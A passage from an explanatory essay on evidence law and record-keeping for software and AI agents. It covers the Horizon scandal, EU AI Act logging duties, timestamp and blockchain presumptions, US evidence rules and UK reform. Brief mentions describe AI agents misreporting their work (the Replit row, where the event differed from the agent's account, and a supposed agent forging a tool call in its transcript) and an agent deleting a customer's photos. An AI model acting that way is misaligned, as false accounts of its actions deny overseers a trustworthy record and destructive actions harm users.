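The British Post Office's Horizon accounting software led to far more wrongful blame than any of the other cases, although it was not AI. Fujitsu supplied the software, and the Post Office began installing it in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, counted their cash and compared it with the amount Horizon calculated they should have. If they had less, the Post Office usually told them to pay the difference.

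A mismatch between a branch's cash count and Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could mean that the record was wrong or that money was missing. The Post Office generally assumed that Horizon was right. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting, and its cases and those brought by other prosecutors led to more than 900 convictions. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was convicted of stealing about £74,000 and went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. The legal presumption that computers work properly made such cases harder to defend.

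A Horizon fault could easily create a false debt. In 2015, a user at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record the transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller outlet. The screen failed to close, so the user pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts showed £24,000 that had never existed. A hash chain would have preserved all four entries without revealing that three were false.

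Fujitsu could also change branch records remotely, which the Post Office publicly denied for years. In 2019, in a civil case brought by Alan Bates and 554 other claimants, the High Court in London found that Fujitsu staff had been able to insert, edit or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Some inserted entries could look like the subpostmaster's own. The judge also found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause apparent shortfalls, and that its earlier version was "not remotely robust".

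Subpostmasters who suspected a software fault had no practical way to prove it, because much of the evidence was in records they could not see. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing in the civil case. Fujitsu also held more detailed transaction data than a branch could view, but the Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining it.

In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and that prosecuting these people had been an abuse of the court's process. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions without requiring individual appeals. The Post Office and Fujitsu have apologised. Paul Patterson, Fujitsu's European head, told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute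 to compensation.

### Where the five cases fit

None of these disputes depended on an anchor in the strict sense, so the table counts any relevant copy or report held by an outsider as the outside record.

| Case | Closest pattern | Record that would have settled the factual dispute sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides v. Tesla | All agree, but the log was missing for years | A forensic copy of the Autopilot computer, made by the police in 2019 |
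| Katy | All agree on present evidence, and only the driver's account differs | Pedal and speed data that police could read at once, with video of the driver |
| Cruise | The outside record alone differs | The full video, delivered to every regulator on 3 October |
| Replit | The event differs from the agent's account, with no outside record | The platform's list of available backups |
| Horizon | The event differs from the log, or the log alone differs after a remote change | Fujitsu's records of known errors and remote changes |

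In all five cases, the useful record either existed or would have been fairly easy to make, but the person who needed it couldn't get it or didn't know to look for it. Anchoring would have helped most with Horizon's remote changes, if each branch had deposited its own daily hash with an outside party. It might also have shortened the dispute in Benavides, since a hash deposited at the time of the upload would have shown that a snapshot existed.

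These are selected cases, so they can't show how common such disputes are. They became well known because somebody was killed, badly hurt or imprisoned, or had a large online following, and because the missing evidence eventually came out. If the highway patrol had thrown away the Autopilot computer, the Benavides case might have looked like an ordinary crash with no surviving snapshot.

Official figures don't provide the missing information. US carmakers must report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that Tesla has filed about 85% of these reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. Its share may be high partly because people drive so many miles with its systems. Tesla redacts the description of what happened in 99.9% of its reports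 as confidential business information, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Lambert has been matching the remaining details, such as the city, month and time, to local news reports of crashes. This can identify a crash, but it can't show whether the car's data agreed with the driver's account.

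## What courts and regulators require and accept

In the five disputes, the people who needed a record usually had to get it from a company with a stake in the outcome. Some laws now require such companies to keep logs. Most of these laws don't cover the shop's refund agent, but if the $1,800 refund goes to court, the rules of evidence will still determine how much the shop's log counts as evidence.

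### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. These include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and scoring people's credit, and AI in products covered by Annex I that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. An agent that answers complaints and issues refunds fits neither group, so the Act doesn't require the shop to log refund R-4471.

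Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

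Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition by camera: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, as Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A lender could probably comply and still be unable to prove that a person approved a particular loan.

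None of the three articles requires a hash chain, an outside timestamp or a second writer. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave, but this doesn't stop an operator from editing its own log. An auditor may find two logs of one decision, because the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control, but nobody has to make the two logs independent or compare them.

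Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A deployer could lawfully delete a log after six months and still need it for a lawsuit in the third year.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

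Two of the standards concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how AI systems record events, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A company that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but only after the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. Following a standard is voluntary, so even if a final text recommends hashing, an operator could meet Article 12 another way.

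### Stricter rules for cars and brokers

Some older recording rules are more specific.

| Rule | What it covers | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In cars with automated lane keeping, the times when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision | "Adequate protection against manipulation", such as an anti-tampering design |
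| US regulation 49 CFR Part 563 | In cars with an event data recorder, the speed, throttle or accelerator position and brake use just before a crash | None specified |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 63a | Time and position whenever control passes between the driver and an automated system | None in the section itself |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 | Brokers' electronic business records | Write-once storage, or an audit trail of every change and deletion |

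None of these rules requires a second, independent record of events. Rule 17a-4 requires a backup or similar redundancy, but a backup only copies what the broker's own system recorded.

Two of the car rules address access to data, which caused so much trouble in Key Largo. Part 563 requires a carmaker that fits an event data recorder to ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available. The rule doesn't cover richer data such as the Autopilot snapshot. It also wouldn't have shown whether the driving system was on in the Katy crash, because it requires a pedal reading but not the status of driver assistance. The German law requires the car's keeper to arrange access to the data for anyone who needs it for a claim over an accident. It also extends storage from six months to three years if the car was in an accident.

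Rule 17a-4 shows that a regulator can demand tamper evidence from ordinary businesses. The rule would also suit the shop, because an audit trail of every change would have preserved the entry that the manager overwrote and recorded who overwrote it and when.

### What a hash or timestamp proves in court

Suppose the shop kept its original false entry, "refunded $180", and had an outside company timestamp the hash at five o'clock. The table shows what the shop would gain under each of several rules if it relied on that entry in court.

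| Rule | What the shop must supply | What the court accepts unless someone disproves it | Effect for the $180 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, qualified timestamp | A token from an approved provider | The date and time are accurate and the stamped data are unchanged | The hash existed at 5:00 |
| EU, qualified electronic ledger | An entry in a ledger that approved providers run | The entries are in the right order and unchanged | The entry came before later ones |
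| US Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) | A qualified person's certificate about the system that made the record | The record is authentic | The printout came from the shop's system |
| US Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that a copy matches, usually by its hash | The copy is authentic | The auditor's copy matches the shop's file |
| China, Online Litigation Rules, Article 16 | A blockchain record that passes a technical check | Nobody changed the data after they went on the chain | The entry is the same as at 5:00 |

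In the US rows, which differ slightly from the others, a certificate satisfies the authenticity requirement without a live witness, but the other side can still dispute the record at trial.

The EU presumptions come from the eIDAS Regulation and apply only to "qualified" services, whose providers a national authority has approved and put on a public list. A timestamp from any other provider is still admissible, but the shop has to persuade the court that it is reliable. Lawmakers added the presumption for ledgers in 2024, and it excludes Bitcoin and Ethereum because no approved provider runs them. An EU shop that wants to prove times easily should therefore buy a qualified timestamp and use a blockchain anchor only as a supplement.

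The EU presumption for timestamps covers only the stamped hash, so the shop must still produce the exact entry behind it.

Rule 902(13) seems to go further because it applies to a system that "produces an accurate result". A technician who knew that the harness copied amounts from the agent's messages couldn't honestly certify that, but one who didn't know might sign, and the court would treat the printout as authentic. The drafters anticipated this. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the US federal rules, quotes their explanation that a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the same confusion between authentication and reliability in the wording of a neighbouring rule.

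A US court can also exclude an authentic log offered as a business record if its source or the way someone prepared it suggests that it is untrustworthy. The customer could argue that copying amounts from an agent's closing messages makes the log untrustworthy. A federal court would rarely hear a dispute over $1,620, because suits under state law between people from different states usually need more than $75,000 at stake. But many state courts have similar rules of evidence.

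Under a statute in the US state of Vermont, a record on a blockchain can qualify for presumptions that it is authentic, that its date is right and that the named person recorded it. No presumption extends to the truthfulness of the contents.

### Before and after the chain in China

The Online Litigation Rules of China's Supreme People's Court, in force since August 2021, treat whether data were true before anchoring separately from what happened to them afterward.

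Article 16 contains the presumption about the period after anchoring. If the other side gives good reasons to doubt it, Article 17 directs the court to consider whether the storage platform meets national standards, and whether the party that used the platform has a stake in it and interfered with the storage.

Under Article 18, a party can argue, with evidence or reasons, that the data were already false when they went on the blockchain. The court can then ask the party relying on the data where they came from, how its system generated them, and whether a notary or other records support them. If that party has no evidence or reasonable explanation, and nothing else corroborates the data, the court won't accept them as authentic.

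In the refund example, the customer's bank statement would be enough to raise the objection. The shop would have to explain how its harness arrived at $180, and an honest explanation would make the entry worthless as evidence.

A Chinese court had reasoned similarly before these rules existed. In a 2018 copyright case, the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted web pages whose hashes a storage company had put on the Bitcoin and Factom blockchains. The court checked that the hashes matched, and also examined whether the storage company was independent of the claimant and whether its software had captured the pages reliably.

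This seems the best of the approaches. Article 18 lets the other side question how anchored data originated, and the party that knows is then expected to answer. It creates no presumption that the data are true or false.

### The stalled US rule on AI evidence

Proposed Rule 707 would regulate reliability, which Rule 902 does not address. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules was worried that parties would present an AI system's conclusions without an expert whom the other side could question. The first version covered "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. After public comments, the committee kept the expert-opinion limit but replaced "machine-generated" evidence with the products of artificial intelligence. The party offering such evidence would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and would ordinarily need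 an expert to explain how the system produced it.

The draft probably wouldn't apply to the shop's log, because an entry recording a refund isn't an expert opinion. It would be more likely to cover a causal grade from a system such as Audita, if the shop offered the grade as evidence that the model's supplier was responsible. Under the committee's draft note, judges would consider, among other things, what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Poor logs could therefore lead a judge to exclude an AI system's conclusions even where no law required the logs.

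The comments were divided. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association wrote that people already use AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem yet. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice considered the published version too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

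The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. A party claiming that AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. The draft might apply to an agent that wrote a false tool call into its own transcript, but it wouldn't apply to the shop's harness, which is ordinary software copying the wrong field.

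### Lost evidence in US federal courts

Suppose the shop demands its $1,620 back, and the customer replies that the agent offered $1,800 as compensation. Both sides agree on what the bank paid, so the bank's record can't settle the dispute. They need the record of the conversation, which the shop has lost.

In a US federal civil case, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure would take the court through these steps:

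1. Did the shop have a duty to keep the conversation? The duty starts when a party should expect a lawsuit, so it probably began with the customer's refusal to pay, if not earlier.
2. Did the shop lose it by failing to take reasonable steps? A disk failure despite sensible backups wouldn't count.
3. Can anyone restore or replace it? If the model's provider still has a copy, the rule imposes no penalty for the loss.
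4. Did the loss harm the customer's case? If so, the court can order what is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the lost log.
5. Did the shop intend to deprive the customer of the evidence? Only then can the court presume that the conversation was unfavourable to the shop, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against it.

Before 2015, some federal courts allowed the presumption that lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, even when the loss was only negligent. The current rule does not allow this, because information lost through carelessness may well have favoured that party. If the manager forgot to renew a storage subscription, the missing conversation is as likely to help the shop as to hurt it, whereas deleting it on the day the customer's letter arrived would suggest that it was unhelpful.

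Under the rule, a second writer can help the operator as well as its opponents. An operator that has arranged for an outside copy can usually replace lost records, in which case the rule's last two steps don't apply.

Rule 37(e) applies only to records that existed. A company whose harness never logged conversations has lost no records, so it may be better off under this rule than one that logged them carelessly. A duty to create logs has to come from another law, such as Article 12 for high-risk systems.

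### The EU's presumptions about defective products

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only natural persons can claim under it, for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data, so it wouldn't help with the refund, where the shop is a business that has lost money.

Suppose instead that the shop sells photo books, and its agent deletes a customer's only copies of family photographs. The customer could sue the manufacturer of the agent's software, which may be the shop or another company. The customer would normally have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the loss.

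Article 9 helps the customer get the evidence. Once the customer has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can ask for disclosure from the customer too. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
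- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

The second of these covers products that lack the logging equipment the law requires, according to the directive's introduction. So once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, a high-risk system that can't log may count as defective for that reason. The court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the customer has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

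These presumptions bear more directly on the facts in dispute than any attached to a timestamp. They let a court decide a case without a log, but they don't establish that a log is true. Article 9 covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so a manufacturer that deleted the log before anyone asked for it, or never made one, can argue that it withheld nothing. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have allowed a court to order someone to preserve evidence, and to presume a breach of duty if they disobeyed, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

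### The British presumption and its reform

Of the presumptions here, the one in England and Wales comes closest to presuming that a record is true. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as a presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A court that assumes the computer worked will usually also assume that its figures are right, as happened with Horizon.

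Suppose the shop is English, its log shows a refund of $180, and $1,620 is missing. The police charge the manager with theft. The prosecution relies on the log, and the court presumes that the harness was working. The manager needs evidence of a fault in software they may no longer be allowed to access. A bank statement showing that the customer received $1,800 would end the case. Subpostmasters could not produce such a statement because the sums they were accused of taking had never existed.

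Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record to show that nobody had misused the computer and that it had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* says this became difficult as computer evidence multiplied, and that the Law Commission concluded in 1997 that the section served "no useful purpose". The Commission relied partly on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering bad data, but Horizon's errors were often neither.

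Section 69 may also have protected defendants less than its wording suggests. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective who knew how the tills worked could vouch for them without being a computer expert. That knowledge would let a witness spot a jammed till, but not a harness that copied the wrong field.

Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, first tried to restore section 69. She argued that its repeal had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases. In March 2026 she proposed a lighter scheme that would abolish the presumption. A court could still admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably do so, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Under this scheme, if the manager had challenged the evidence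 and given a plausible reason, the prosecution would have had to show that it was reliable.

She withdrew the amendment. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that after meeting the minister he expected a change through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. Lord Keen complained that the official call for evidence had closed in April 2025 without a result. The UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026) became law on 8 May without her clause. Changing the criminal rules wouldn't necessarily help in civil cases, and Parallel Parliament records that Arbuthnot asked for a promise on those too.

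AI agents complicate the reform. The government wanted to distinguish software-generated evidence from other digital material, such as text messages and photographs, according to SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. The refund agent's closing message belongs in both groups because it is a message to a customer that software wrote.

### Who should carry the burden of a missing log

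The main argument for putting the burden on the operator is that nobody else can meet it. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a person needs access to a computer system to get most of the evidence that would rebut the presumption. Computer Weekly also reports that BCS, the British professional body for IT, told the ministry that defendants in cases like Horizon struggled to obtain system logs and error reports. The operator also chooses the harness, the storage and the retention period. Backing up a log and anchoring it every ten minutes would cost the shop a few dollars a day at most, far less than a customer would pay an expert to reconstruct one afternoon's events.

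Operators also respond to incentives. If losing a log costs less than producing it, some logs will disappear.

The practical argument against requiring such proof is volume. Almost every case now involves records from a phone, a till or a payment system, and most of these records are right. If someone had to prove each system sound before a court would look at its output, trials would take longer and guilty people might escape on technicalities. Arbuthnot replied that, according to a letter from the minister, France, Germany and India are all stricter about computer evidence, and that their criminal courts still function. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, predicts in *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025) that lawyers would soon settle on what evidence is enough, which would reduce the extra work. That is plausible for banks and phone companies, which use the same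 systems in thousands of cases, but less convincing for a small shop with its own harness.

Always assuming the worst about a missing log could also be unfair, because the log may have helped the operator, which is the objection behind Rule 37(e). A rule requiring that assumption would encourage operators to keep everything forever, including customers' private messages.

Most of this objection no longer applies if the burden moves only after the other side has shown something. Chakrabarti's amendment, China's Article 18, the US draft on deepfakes and the EU's disclosure rule all work roughly this way, though they differ in how much must be shown first. The threshold has to be low, because someone without access to the log can't give detailed reasons for doubting it. In the argument over compensation, the customer's own screenshot of the chat should be enough. The shop would then have to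 produce the conversation or show that it had lost it despite taking reasonable care. If it could do neither, the court would be entitled to accept the screenshot.

Criminal cases need a different rule. When the manager is on trial, the shop isn't a party, and a missing log should count against the prosecution if it wants to rely on the shop's system. Presuming guilt from a missing log would conflict with the presumption of innocence when the operator is on trial. A separate offence of failing to keep a required log would be fairer, because the prosecution could prove that failure directly.
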